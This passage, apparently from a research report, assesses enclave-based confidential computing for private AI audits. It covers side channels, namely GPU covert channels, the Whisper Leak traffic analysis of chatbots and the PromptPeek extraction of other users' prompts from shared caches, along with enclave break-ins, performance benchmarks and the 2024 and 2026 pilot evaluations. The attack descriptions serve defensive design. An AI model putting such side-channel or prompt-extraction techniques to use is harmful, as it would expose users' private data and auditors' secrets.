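| Whether a user has mentioned a pregnancy | 1 bit | 0.05 seconds |
| The auditor's 200 questions, compressed | 6 kB | 40 minutes |
| A trillion-parameter model, at 4 bits per parameter | 500 GB | About 6,300 years |

An allow-list that forbids network functions would not stop this, because running a model normally involves moving data between a GPU and main memory. Song and colleagues found it effective either to place customers on separate memory controllers, the circuits that connect a processor to its memory, or to keep the pattern of memory use constant. Renting the whole server is simpler and leaves no other customer on the machine to receive the message.

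The fast links between GPUs can leak information in similar ways. *NVBleed* (2025) describes covert channels over NVLink that use delays on a shared link or the GPU's performance counters. Blackwell's encrypted NVLink hides the data but still reveals how busy the link is. NVIDIA turns off performance counters in full confidential mode, and giving every GPU in the server to one enclave removes most of the remaining risk. For audits that need many machines, Trask and colleagues warned after the 2024 trial that the timing of communication between GPUs could reveal proprietary information about the model. They left this problem to future research.

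### Packet sizes and shared caches

Someone who can see only the network traffic may learn about a conversation. Encryption usually preserves a message's length, so when a chatbot sends its answer one token at a time, each packet's size is a clue to the token's length. In 2025, Microsoft researchers described Whisper Leak, an attack that infers the topic of an encrypted chatbot conversation from packet sizes and timing. An internet provider or a government could do this without access to the server.

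An audit can avoid most of this leakage because nobody is waiting for the answers. The enclave can keep all 120,000 responses inside and send one report of fixed size at the end. The auditor can also pad its 200 questions with blank characters to 1,000 characters each, for a total of only 200 kB. User memories vary more in length, so padding them adds more data, but padding each to one of a few standard sizes would hide most of the differences.

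The host can still time each answer as it passes between the CPU and the GPU. Running the questions in a secret random order, different for each user, would make it harder to match a slow answer to its question. Always generating the same number of tokens would hide more but would waste computing time.

Shared caches are a risk when one service answers many people. Some services save computation by caching the intermediate results for a piece of text and reusing them when another prompt begins the same way. The second prompt then runs faster, which can reveal that someone else has already sent that text. Jo and colleagues cite PromptPeek, an attack in which one customer of a shared service extracts another's prompts. An audit can safely reuse the cached results for one user's memory across all 200 questions, but should clear the cache before the next user.

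### Does breaking an enclave take collusion?

| What the attacker controls | Who could do it | What is at risk |
|---|---|---|
| The memory modules and the host's kernel | The host, or an insider with both kinds of access | Everything, through forged reports |
| The host's software | The host's administrators, or an intruder | Everything on Milan processors; questions and memories in some CPU-only systems |
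| A program on the same GPU | Another customer, or the developer or auditor | Everything on some ordinary GPUs; not shown in confidential mode |
| Another GPU in the same server | Another customer | Answer lengths and refusals; questions and memories if code inside cooperates |
| The network | An internet provider or government | The topics and lengths of questions and answers |

No attack in the table requires the chip maker's cooperation, so the claim by Trask and colleagues is too strong. They do state the condition that the chip's secrets must not leak, but TEE.fail and the attack on Milan show that a host can extract them by itself. Trask and colleagues also write that a machine cannot misreport its firmware version, which is no longer true of Milan. Their statement about physically inspecting memory is also too optimistic, because TEE.fail obtains a signing key that makes the encryption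 irrelevant, without recovering the memory-encryption key.

An enclave protects its contents from the host unless the host colludes with the chip maker, attacks a machine physically or finds a flaw that the verifier has not ruled out. This is still much better than an ordinary server, because a dishonest company has to plan an attack, involve skilled employees and risk exposure if one of them talks.

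In its pilot, Google supplied the model, the machines and the attestation service, so it would not have needed Intel's or NVIDIA's help to mislead the auditor. There is no sign that it abused this position, but the auditor had to trust Google's conduct as well as the hardware.

### Defences worth paying for

For a high-value audit, the best protection against physical attack is a data centre that neither the developer nor the auditor controls. The verifier should also accept only processors on a list of those known to be there. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects have begun to check locations or processors in this way since learning of TEE.fail. Intel says that a platform's owner can help by identifying which certificates belong to its machines. A processor list also prevents an attacker from using keys stolen from other machines, which physical security at the data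 centre cannot do.

These checks help less when the developer owns the building. The auditor could then ask for an independent person to seal the server before the test and inspect it afterwards. This would deter anyone from installing an interposer in the audit's own machine, and the processor list would block keys from other machines. The developer would still control the host's software, so prompt updates and a strict minimum firmware version would still be needed.

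Short-lived keys limit some losses. If each user's memory has its own key, and the enclave receives that key only when the user's turn comes, an attacker who breaks in after 200 of the 300 users can read only the remaining 100 users' memories. These keys don't protect against an enclave that was forged from the start, because every user would hand over a key in turn. Running the test first with invented users and questions the auditor is willing to reveal would not expose the forgery, because a patient attacker would return correct results and wait for the real data.

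The parties should therefore choose where to host the enclave according to how much harm a leak would do. An auditor can replace test questions after a suspected leak, and the retired questions lose most of their value. A developer cannot make stolen weights secret again, and a user cannot replace a medical history. For weights and memories, a neutral building and a dedicated server are worth the extra cost, while an auditor with a few hundred replaceable questions could reasonably accept an up-to-date enclave in a large commercial cloud.

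## Measured performance costs

A GPU in confidential mode computes almost as fast as an ordinary one. The slowdown comes mainly from encrypted traffic between the CPU and the GPU, so it depends on how often a program uses that link. Published measurements range from no detectable slowdown to responses that take more than twice as long.

### A fast GPU behind a slow link

*The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) measured calculation and copying separately on an NVIDIA B300. Multiplying large matrices, which is most of a language model's work, ran at 99.8% of normal speed. Copying data from the CPU to the GPU slowed from 55 to 11 GB per second.

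Prompts and answers are small, so copying speed matters little while a model is generating text. A fixed delay on every command matters more. The CPU starts each GPU operation with a command called a kernel launch, and producing one token can take hundreds of them. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, the company Confidential AI timed a launch on a B200 at 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode. The extra time for each step of text generation is therefore roughly

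extra time = number of launches × 12 microseconds.

The company checked this formula on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model answering eight requests at once. Each step took 4.51 milliseconds normally and 6.79 in confidential mode. The difference corresponds to about 185 launches, the number the software was sending.

Software can avoid most of these launches by recording a sequence of commands as what NVIDIA calls a CUDA graph, then replaying it with a single instruction. In a synthetic test, a step took 2.41 times as long in confidential mode when the CPU sent every command separately, and 1.04 times as long when it replayed the whole step as one graph.

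Copying each newly generated token from the GPU to the CPU causes another delay. Normally the CPU prepares the next step during this copy, but in confidential mode it has to wait for the copy to finish, which leaves the GPU idle. On standard software, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model produced 34 to 39% fewer tokens per second in confidential mode. With a patch that moves the waiting to a background task, a 72-billion-parameter model typically produced about 1% fewer.

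Yin and Wang profiled vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, and instead traced almost all of the slowdown to small copies that each needed newly allocated memory. They found no sign that launches caused it. Both explanations attribute the slowdown to the link between CPU and GPU, and both suggest that better software can remove much of it. Changing one vLLM setting recovered 57% of the loss in Yin and Wang's main test.

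### What the benchmarks found

*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024), an early study by the confidential computing company Phala, reported an overhead of under 7% for typical use. Later results vary much more.

*Mind the Trust Gap*, a Stanford paper by Biderman, Narayan and Ré, reports tests of models of three sizes on an H100. With inputs of about 8,000 tokens, confidential mode added less than 1% to the response time of a 32-billion-parameter model. When the GPU answered 4 to 16 requests at once, confidential mode slowed an 8-billion-parameter model by 4.6% and a 3-billion-parameter model by 28.5%. A larger model does more calculation per command, so the fixed delays from confidential mode make up a smaller share of its time.

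*OpenPcc* found a modest slowdown for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, also on an H100. The median wait for the first token rose by 6.7%, and later tokens came 3.8% more slowly. The unprotected system used the same gateway and message format, so the comparison isolates the effect of confidentiality well.

Schambach and colleagues reported a throughput loss of 35 to 63% for a model of the same size on an H200. Their software stored the weights in a compact format and was optimised for speed, which probably made the fixed delays a larger share of the total time. The tests also used short prompts and answers of 128 tokens each, and the software dated from January 2025, before the recent patches.

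Blackwell GPUs tend to lose more performance in confidential mode than Hopper GPUs. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) found that a launch takes 3.5 times as long in confidential mode on a B300, but about twice as long on an H200. For a busy server running vLLM, they suggest planning for a loss of about 14% on Hopper and 25 to 30% on Blackwell. The same delay also takes up a larger share of the runtime on a faster chip. When Yin and Wang ran one workload on two Blackwell GPUs, performance fell by about 10% on the RTX PRO 6000 and 26% on the much faster B300.

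NVIDIA reports performance losses of 1.0 to 7.5% on B300 hardware. It used a version of SGLang patched for confidential mode, so its result does not contradict the larger losses others measured on unpatched software.

| Source | Type of source | Hardware | Model and conditions | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Vendor | Hopper | Several models, typical use | Under 7% |
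| Biderman and colleagues | University | 1 H100 | 32 billion parameters, long inputs | Under 1% more response time |
| Biderman and colleagues | University | 1 H100 | 3 billion parameters, 4 to 16 requests at once | 28.5% slowdown |
| *OpenPcc* | Research prototype | 1 H100 | Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 6.7% on the first token, 3.8% on later ones |
| Schambach and colleagues | University and companies | 1 H200 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 35–63% of throughput, 11–38% on the first token |
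| NVIDIA | Vendor | B300 server | Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters, patched software | 1.0–7.5% of throughput |
| Confidential AI | Vendor | 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters, patched software | About 3% of throughput |
| Yin and Wang | Vendor | 1 B300 | Four models of 26 to 35 billion parameters, standard software | 13–28% of throughput |
| Verma and Drean | Vendor | 8 B300s | Kimi K2.6, standard software | 49–118% more time per token |

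The last row measures time per token instead of throughput, which makes the slowdown look worse than it is. A 118% increase in time per token reduces throughput by about 54%.

All the Blackwell figures come from companies that sell confidential hardware or services. Their commercial interest is a reason for caution about the lowest reported losses, but Phala and Tinfoil, where Verma and Drean work, also published large ones. Small differences mean little, partly because most of Yin and Wang's B300 figures come from single runs. Confidential AI once measured a 16% loss on a workload whose true loss was 2%, because an earlier test had left the GPU in a faulty state. None of these studies tested Rubin GPUs.

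### Models that need many GPUs

Confidential mode also slows the exchange of partial results between GPUs that share a model. Confidential AI found that confidential mode reduced the bandwidth between B200s by 10 to 18% and raised the delay for a small message from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. Encryption may not be the main cause, because Verma and Drean measured nearly the same added delay on Hopper, which does not encrypt these links. They attribute the delay to setup work in NVIDIA's closed firmware. On Blackwell, confidential mode also stops the switches between GPUs from adding up partial results, so the GPUs must do it themselves.

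An auditor can reduce the performance loss by using no more GPUs than the model needs. Splitting MiniMax-M2.7 across four B200s instead of eight halved the loss to 1.5% and gave 94% of the eight-GPU throughput.

How the software splits the model across GPUs matters especially for testing memory, because memory makes prompts longer. When pairs of GPUs shared attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones, the performance loss grew from 9.0% with inputs of about 4,000 tokens to 14.5% with inputs of 32,000. In another test, each GPU handled attention alone, and the loss shrank from 11.1% to 1.9% over the same range. The two tests used different models, but the opposite trends are consistent with longer prompts creating more traffic between GPUs only when the GPUs share attention.

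The largest gap in the evidence is for models that run on several machines. DaoCloud's *From Day 0 to Production SLAs* (2026) describes serving the open model GLM-5.2 on 24 B300s in three servers, without mentioning confidential mode. Some GPUs processed prompts and others generated answers, so the system had to pass large intermediate results between them. Without a direct route from GPU to network card, this arrangement would be slower and harder to build in confidential mode, but Confidential AI did not measure how much slower. Trask and colleagues expect larger models to need clusters of confidential machines, so that measurement could matter more to a leading developer than any in the table.

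### The cost of looking inside the model

Pour Demain's June 2026 test of GLM-5.1 on eight H200s gives the best evidence on audits that record a model's activations. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that confidential mode slowed the model by 6.7% in ordinary serving and 33.4% during activation capture. They also give timings in seconds, which appear to come from a second, unnamed model that slowed by 11.1% and 38.3%.

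Most of the increase comes from a side effect of the capture tool, vLLM-Lens. The tool copies activations with small pieces of Python code, which do not run when the GPU replays a recorded sequence of commands. It therefore turns recording off, so the CPU has to send each command separately across the encrypted link. When the testers turned recording off without using the tool, confidential mode slowed the model by 33.1%, nearly as much as with the tool.

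The table applies these timings to the hypothetical audit's 120,000 responses, treating each timing as one response and running them one after another.

| Configuration | Seconds per response, confidential mode off | On | Hours for the audit, confidential mode off | On |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary serving, with recorded commands | 0.445 | 0.494 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| Recording off, no capture tool | 1.589 | 2.114 | 53.0 | 70.5 |
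| Activation capture | 1.567 | 2.168 | 52.2 | 72.3 |

Capture adds 37.4 hours to the audit without confidential mode, while confidential mode adds only 1.6 hours to ordinary serving. Using both adds 18.4 hours more than the sum of these, because capture creates the kind of traffic that confidential mode's encryption slows down.

McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest changing the tool so that only the layers under study run without recordings, but nobody has tested this. An auditor could save time now by capturing activations for only a sample of the responses. If 5% were enough to study the model's internals, the whole confidential audit would take about 19 hours instead of 72.

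### Answering many questions at once

The hours in the table are better for comparing configurations than for predicting how long a real audit would take. McCann-Sayles and Verma do not say how long the answers were, and 0.445 seconds is too short for a large model to write several paragraphs. A real audit would also process many questions at once.

In Confidential AI's measurements, MiniMax-M2.7 running on eight B200s in confidential mode produced 177 tokens per second for one request at a time and 5,717 for 128 requests at once. If the audit's answers averaged 500 tokens, its 60 million tokens would take almost four days at the lower rate and about three hours at the higher one. Confidential mode accounts for only about ten minutes of those three hours. The estimate is slightly optimistic because the benchmark used answers of about 2,000 tokens, and confidential mode slows shorter answers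 more.

Processing questions together does not require mixing users, because the enclave can finish one person's 200 questions before loading the next person's memory.

### Costs outside the timed runs

These benchmarks exclude model loading, which can take much longer in an enclave. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites earlier research in which swapping models was slower in confidential mode. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 59 GiB model onto a B300 with standard software. They cut this to 8.4 seconds by opening several encrypted connections in advance and copying through all of them at once.

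At the same rates, loading 1 TB of weights would take about 75 minutes with the standard software and a little over two minutes with the improved version. The difference hardly matters if the enclave loads the weights once. But if it restarted after each of the 300 users for extra security, loading alone would take almost 16 days with the standard software and 11 hours with the improved version. For a model this size, clearing the GPU's memory between users is more practical.

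A user's memory is usually small enough to load almost instantly as text. The intermediate results that the model computes from it are larger, and software sometimes moves them to CPU memory to free space on the GPU. Yin and Wang found that moving 1.1 GiB of these results back to the GPU delayed the first token by 0.94 seconds in confidential mode, compared with 0.41 seconds normally. Encryption would add almost nine hours if this happened for all 60,000 answers that use memory, but less than three minutes if the enclave moved the results back once per user and kept them on the GPU.

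Attestation takes little time by comparison. Schambach and colleagues measured 1.2 seconds for the CPU and GPU together, but their verifier ran on the same machine and skipped some checks that their pre-production hardware did not support. *OpenPcc* reports 2.0 to 3.3 seconds with outside verification services, and Biderman and colleagues report 2 to 6 seconds. Even if each of the 300 users needed a separate six-second check, the total would be half an hour.

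Renting an idle server can easily cost more than running the test. The longest run in the table uses 578 GPU-hours on eight GPUs, while reserving the same server for a week of code review uses 1,344. The parties should therefore finish reviewing each other's code and rehearse on a cheaper machine before renting the full server.

Staff time would probably cost more than GPU time. At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, the audit's GPU time would cost about $360 in ordinary serving without confidential mode and $1,700 with both confidential mode and activation capture. Two reviewers, each paid an assumed $100 an hour, would cost $8,000 for a 40-hour week. Engineers may also need longer to find out why an unfamiliar model runs slowly, because confidential mode disables detailed GPU profiling.

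### Applying the figures to proprietary systems

Benchmarks on open models measure properties of the hardware that also affect proprietary models. A launch on a B200 takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode, regardless of who owns the weights. A developer that knows how many launches its software makes can therefore estimate part of its slowdown.

The percentages transfer less well because they depend on serving software that outsiders cannot see. For example, speculative decoding speeds up generation by guessing several tokens ahead and checking them together, but Verma and Drean found that it raised the overhead on a single Blackwell GPU from 21–26% to about 70%. A developer that relies on similar techniques could lose much more performance than in the best benchmarks, or much less if its engineers have already adapted them to confidential mode.

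The hardware may differ too. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* (elsiejang1) points out that Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's and Google's chips as well as NVIDIA's. Measurements on an NVIDIA H200 or B300 are poor evidence about performance on the other two companies' chips.

Google's pilot with Gemini does not supply the missing measurement. Trask and colleagues put the overhead at less than 5%, but they took that figure from a 2023 source rather than measuring it on Gemini. A developer could provide better evidence by running the same prompts on its own system with confidential mode on and off and publishing the performance ratio.

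Such a comparison should also check whether the answers change. Confidential mode disables some fast GPU routines, and their replacements may round numbers differently, which could occasionally change the token the model chooses. These differences should not bias the measured effect of memory much, because both halves of the audit would run in the same enclave. They matter more if the auditor wants to claim that the failure rates themselves match those of the public product.

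## Enclave evaluations carried out so far

In the summer of 2026, two outside organisations tested a proprietary Google model in an enclave, using questions that the enclave was meant to hide from Google. A 2024 rehearsal of the process used a public model and public questions. These three tests are the main practical evidence that a developer and an auditor can share an enclave, but none of them used private user memory. All three were voluntary, and the participants wrote the main accounts of them, so the tests are best treated as case reports.

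### The 2024 rehearsal

OpenMined ran the trial with the UK's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic to find out whether two organisations could agree on a test and carry it out together. According to the 2024 report by Trask and colleagues, the trial used GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, in place of Anthropic's private models. It also used five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public collection of biology questions and answers, in place of the institute's confidential data.

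Each organisation used OpenMined's PySyft software to store its asset and a mock version of it on its own computers. The enclave ran on a Microsoft Azure machine with an AMD processor and an H100 GPU. A researcher wrote the test code using the mock versions and submitted it to both organisations, whose staff reviewed all of it. The model and questions were sent to the enclave only after both organisations had approved the code. The enclave ran the test, sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

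With everyone on a single call, the whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4%. People spent the rest drafting and approving the computation. The total excludes setting up the machines and getting permission inside each organisation. Trask and colleagues list the time needed for permission among their measures but give no figure for it.

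*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) says that the test took under two hours once the model and questions were in the enclave. That is consistent with the 71 seconds given in the 2024 report, but readers could take it to mean that the enclave was up to a hundred times slower than it was. The 71-second figure is better to use because the paper cites the 2024 report as its source for the trial.

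The trial was designed to hide only the weights and the questions. The researcher could see the model's full architecture, and Anthropic could read the institute's test code. But the parties' roles were well separated. Microsoft owned the machine, and Microsoft and NVIDIA ran the services that checked the attestation. Neither company had supplied the model or the questions, so neither had an obvious reason to want the hidden material.

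Participants found the technical detail hard to absorb and asked for something as simple as the lock icon browsers show for a secure website. *Designing for Secure Enclave Collaboration*, a case study by a designer who had led work on another OpenMined platform, reports similar reactions from interviews and workshops held between 2021 and 2023. Interviewees, who worked at AI companies, campaign groups and universities or advised on policy, struggled to interpret the enclave's guarantees and to tell how it would enforce the agreed rules, even when it worked as intended. The designer's prototypes included a screen where non-technical staff could read what a test was for and vote on it.

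A lock icon would speed up approval, but it would also hide who had done the checking. In the Gemini tests, that was Google.

### Gemini and the unused questions

The 2026 tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Isaac and colleagues call "frontier class". That label is generous because, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Google had described the model as the fastest and cheapest in the 2.5 family, and it had been on general release since July 2025.

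The evaluation ran on Google's cloud, on one H100 with 80 GB of memory and an Intel processor using TDX. According to the 2026 technical paper by Trask and colleagues, Google loaded the weights uncompressed. The model therefore has at most 80 billion parameters at one byte each, or 40 billion at two, unless part of it stayed in the CPU's memory. Testing a model of that size avoids the hardest engineering problem, which is protecting the traffic between many machines.

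The first outside organisation was AVERI, a non-profit research institute. Its questions came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. According to MLCommons' *continuous prompt stewardship* (2026), the benchmark's first version has 24,000 human-written prompts covering 12 hazard categories, and MLCommons keeps some in reserve to replace others over time. AILuminate scored 75 out of 100 for longevity on BenchRisk, a framework for judging benchmarks, while the median among 26 benchmarks was 5.

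AVERI used reserve prompts that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. If the enclave worked, Google has still never seen the prompts, and MLCommons could return them to the reserve. Whether it does so would show in practice how far it trusts the method.

Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the same model with its own private prompts, which tried to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context. OpenMined says Google saw neither the prompts nor the responses in either test. The Singapore test is less well documented, because Trask and colleagues describe the hardware and grading only for AVERI's test.

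Both tests used PySyft. The table sets its seven-step procedure beside the published details of AVERI's test.

| Step | General procedure | AVERI's test of Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agree | The developer prepares its weights and inference code, and the auditor its questions and scoring code | Google supplied the model; AVERI used MLCommons' prompts |
| 2. Launch | One party starts and pays for the enclave, gaining only the power to switch it off | The enclave ran on Google's cloud |
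| 3. Attest | Each party requests a signed hash of the enclave's software | Google's services signed and verified the report |
| 4. Rehearse (optional) | The parties exchange mock versions of their model and questions | No details published |
| 5. Upload | Each party sends in its secrets and its code, with sensitive lines hidden if necessary | Google sent the weights; AVERI encrypted the prompts |
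| 6. Approve | Each party reviews the other's code, with proof that hidden lines call only permitted functions | Some of Google's code went unchecked, which AVERI accepted |
| 7. Run | The enclave runs the approved code and sends the results to the agreed recipients | AVERI decrypted and graded the answers |

The order of steps 5 and 6 differs from that in the 2024 trial, where both sides approved the code before their secrets left their own computers. In the newer procedure, the secrets are already in the enclave during the review, so a party that rejects the other's code has to rely on PySyft to keep its secrets locked and delete them. Uploading the code first and the secrets after approval would avoid this with little extra work.

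### A result that only Google received

Neither Trask and colleagues nor Carly Tryens, in AVERI's own report on the pilot, gives scores, run times or the number of prompts. According to MINT Research, AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures, and the partners published no score for Gemini.

This is understandable for a first attempt, but it means outsiders cannot tell how the model performed, how long the test took or whether the enclave changed the answers.

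A confidential report also weakens the case for hiding the questions. Isaac and colleagues compare the test to an exam in which a student who has seen the questions gets a meaningless perfect score. Preventing this matters most when other people will rely on the score, and so far only the model's owner has received it. The report could also reveal some of the questions, because a useful description of a failure often hints at the question that caused it, and the enclave can't control what an auditor writes afterwards.

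### What AVERI had to take on trust

Trask and colleagues acknowledge three gaps in the test's security: AVERI could not fully inspect the inference code, outsiders could not reproduce the operating-system builds, and Google controlled the attestation service. Google also owned the model and ran the cloud, so AVERI depended on Google, the company it was testing, for most parts of the system.

| Part of the test | Supplied by | What AVERI had to go on |
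|---|---|---|
| CPU and GPU | Intel and NVIDIA, in Google's cloud | The chip makers' keys and Google's physical security |
| Operating system | Google | Open source code, published hashes and outside validation of the build process |
| Attestation service | Google | Google's word |
| PySyft | OpenMined | Open source code |
| Inference code | Google | Checks on part of it and Google's word for the rest |
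| Weights | Google | No published check that the public product uses the same ones |

The gaps are more serious in combination. Suppose a Google employee had altered the operating system so that it copied the prompts. Rebuilding the system from source would have given AVERI the expected hash, and checking Intel's signature itself would have given it the hash of the altered version. AVERI could do neither in full, so it might not have noticed a false approval from Google's service.

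There is no sign that anything like this happened, and the incentive was small because prompts for testing a cheap, year-old model are worth far less than, for example, a government's questions about biological weapons.

The enclave was probably most useful against accidents, such as a forgotten log carrying prompts into training data. Even when the developer runs the enclave, such accidents are much less likely because the ordinary servers that keep these logs never receive the readable text. Using it was therefore a real improvement on sending the prompts through Google's public interface and relying on a promise. It offered much less protection against a deliberate attempt by Google to read the prompts than against accidents.

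AVERI could have closed the easiest gap by verifying the chip makers' original reports itself. Running the test on another company's cloud would have further reduced AVERI's dependence on Google, but Google would have had to let its weights leave its own machines. Replacing Gemini's proprietary functions with open-source ones would probably have taken the most work, and the team decided against it. AVERI could also have done a rough check on the weights by comparing a few answers with the public product's.

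The published accounts also come from people with a stake in the project. Half of the technical paper's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, and its lead author, Andrew Trask, lists both Google and OpenMined. Google was also an early funder of PySyft. AVERI says it took no payment for the work. Its policy is to refuse cash from leading AI companies, but it accepts free use of models from several of them, including Google DeepMind. These ties are disclosed and don't imply that the accounts are wrong, and it counts in the paper's favour that it openly describes its own gaps. But even the fullest outside account, by MINT Research, had to rely on what the participants published.

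### Is "double-blind" the right name?

These tests have no agreed name. Google and OpenMined use "double-blind". Beers and Toner write of "mutual secrecy", a term the technical paper also uses. Tinfoil (2026), which hosted Pour Demain's test of a public model in June of that year, prefers "verifiable clean room".

The main reason to avoid the term "double-blind" is its medical meaning. In a double-blind drug trial, neither the patients nor the researchers know who is receiving the drug, so their expectations cannot influence the results. The Gemini tests were not blind in this sense, because AVERI's staff knew whose answers they were grading and Google knew that a test was taking place. The enclave hid each side's property from the other, but it did not prevent a grader's expectations from influencing the results.

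The name also implies stronger protection than the tests provided. Isaac and colleagues state that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", but this was true only if Google's own attestation service and uninspected code behaved as described. The claim to be first is easier to defend, because OpenMined acknowledges that the 2024 trial protected no real secrets, and nobody appears to have published an earlier test in which an enclave held both a company's proprietary language model and another organisation's unpublished questions.

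An audit of user memory would need mutual secrecy, but it could also blind its graders, as some medical trials do. A grader who knows that an answer drew on someone's memories might look harder for signs of flattery. The enclave could therefore mix answers written with and without memory and remove the labels before grading. This would only partly work, because a grader could still infer that an answer mentioning the user's children drew on memory.

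### Why AVERI's grading would not suit private memories

Trask and colleagues illustrate a general design in which the enclave sends the auditor only combined scores. In the 2026 tests, AVERI's staff instead received the full text of every answer, which would expose users' private lives if real memories were loaded. The tests therefore did not cover grading answers that no person may read, which is the part of the process that matters most for memory.

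Human grading would also be slow. At one minute per answer, the 120,000 responses in the hypothetical audit would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. The attestation does not cover human grading, because it happens outside the enclave. If Google had disputed a score, AVERI would have had to either defend it without showing the prompts or reveal them. When a program grades inside the enclave, both sides can at least confirm which program was used.

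The auditor's staff could safely read the half of the answers written without memory, provided the questions contain no personal details. A model in the enclave should still grade both halves, because a difference between graders could be mistaken for an effect of memory. The staff can check the model's grading on the half they can read.

The closest precedent with private records is MedPerf, an MLCommons platform that tests medical AI models on data that never leave the institution holding them. Trask and colleagues report that MedPerf has since evaluated encrypted medical-imaging models inside Confidential Space, the Google product that also hosted the Gemini tests. This suggests that institutions with sensitive records will accept an enclave as a way to work with a secret model.

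But a medical-imaging test is simpler than a test of an assistant with memory. The private images are the test questions, so there are two secrets to protect instead of three. An institution can also give permission for a whole collection of records, whereas the hypothetical audit needs permission from 300 separate people. Software can often score an imaging model by comparing its output with a specialist's markings, while a person or a model has to read personal advice to judge whether it is too flattering.

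PySyft was also used on real user data without an enclave, in the 2023 study of Dailymotion's video recommendations. According to Beers and Toner's paper, the project needed no extensive legal review because the researchers never saw the records. This is encouraging for an audit of user memory, but the arrangement hid the records only from the researchers. Dailymotion held them throughout and could read every question the researchers asked.

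As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an enclave evaluation that used real people's assistant memories. A useful next pilot could reverse the 2026 arrangement by combining volunteers' real memories with a public model and public questions. It would not need a developer's permission and would test the consent, loading, grading and deletion steps that the existing pilots left out.

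### Tests among willing partners

The three tests are good evidence that enclave evaluations are feasible on a small scale. In the 2024 trial, where the stakes were low, a government body and an AI company agreed on a computation within half an hour. For the two 2026 tests, Google's lawyers, engineers and security staff approved the method for a real product. These tests provide little evidence about whether another company would agree, or whether Google would do the same for its strongest model.

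The tests were also easier because the parties were willing to take part. AVERI accepted code it could not inspect, but a more suspicious auditor might have refused. A developer that disliked a test could reject it or keep asking for changes. Beers and Toner suggest that legislation could require companies to accept important research they would rather decline.

Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from January 2028 and publish summaries of them. According to MINT Research, Tryens argues that such rules require audits to be secure and private but give little guidance on how to achieve this. A company legally required to accept an auditor may be less patient with code reviews than one that volunteered for a pilot, and the auditor will have more reason to distrust the company.

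The absence of any reported leak is weak evidence of security. Only AVERI's and Singapore's tests put real secrets at risk. If these two tests were independent and each had a probability q of leaking, both would stay secure with probability (1 − q)². That probability is still 5% when q is 78%, so two tests without a reported leak can hardly rule out even a very leaky system. This reasoning also holds only if someone would have noticed a leak, which is doubtful. If Google had copied the prompts, the only sign might have been a later model that did unusually well on them.

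None of the published accounts describes anyone trying to break in, so more tests between friendly partners would add little to this evidence. A better experiment would put worthless prompts in the enclave and pay a skilled team to steal them, with the same access to the machine, the attestation service and the inference code that the host and developer have. The five biology questions from 2024 would have been ideal prompts for this. The team's methods would show which gaps to close first.

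## Deployed services that process private user data in enclaves

Several companies already offer products that routinely process private messages, recordings and business documents in enclaves. The Gemini tests did not include this kind of private user data. Apple, Google and Cohere also keep their own models in the same protected environment as the user's data. But none of these services involves an outside party supplying secret questions, and the best-known ones keep user data only long enough to answer a request.

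### What outsiders can inspect

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024 to handle requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. The whole server is the protected environment, and Apple says its administrators have no remote login. The user's device encrypts each request so that only servers whose software appears in a public transparency log can decrypt it. Apple has also released a research environment that lets anyone with a suitable Mac run the server software, and it offers up to $1 million for finding a serious vulnerability. Outsiders still have to trust Apple for the hardware.

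Google's Private AI Compute, announced in November 2025, does similar work for Pixel phones, such as summarising recordings. Outsiders can inspect much less of it, because Google has published neither the source nor the binaries, according to *OpenPcc*. They have to rely mainly on a review Google commissioned from the security company NCC Group. The reviewers found a timing weakness, which Google considered low-risk, in the relay that hides users' network addresses. They also concluded that the design limits exposure of user data unless Google as an organisation decides otherwise. The design is therefore useful against a rogue employee, but it doesn't give an auditor testing Google the protection they need from the company itself.

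WhatsApp encrypts messages between phones so that its owner, Meta, cannot read them, but a server that summarises a chat has to decrypt it. Private Processing, which Meta launched in 2025, decrypts and summarises chats in AMD enclaves with NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. Before launch, the security company Trail of Bits found several flaws that would have broken the service's privacy protections, some of them in inputs that the attestation did not cover. Meta says it has fixed them. Checking the enclave's hash would not have revealed those flaws, so the review is better evidence that the service is private than the attestation alone.

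Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, sells its Model Vault service to businesses. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that the encrypted version went on sale in September 2026 at no extra charge. Each customer gets a dedicated deployment. According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, the enclave's measurements cover the firmware, the kernel and the inference software, and the customer's software checks them through Intel's verification service before sending any data. The enclave generates its own encryption keys, so Cohere's network equipment handles only ciphertext.

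Cohere plans to publish the full serving software so that independent auditors can confirm that it doesn't log or export data. Until then, customers can check that an approved program is running but cannot read all of its code. Kerner also found it unclear whether verification happens on every request or only when the machine starts. A Cohere director told Kerner that nobody else can access any customer data, but Cohere's own primer, which is safer to rely on, acknowledges remaining risks from side channels and physical attacks.

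NEAR AI and Phala run open models, which Venice resells, so these companies have no secret weights to protect. Their code is largely public, but the software they share has had only one professional audit, by zkSecurity in 2025. Miller knows of no bug bounty that covers such providers.

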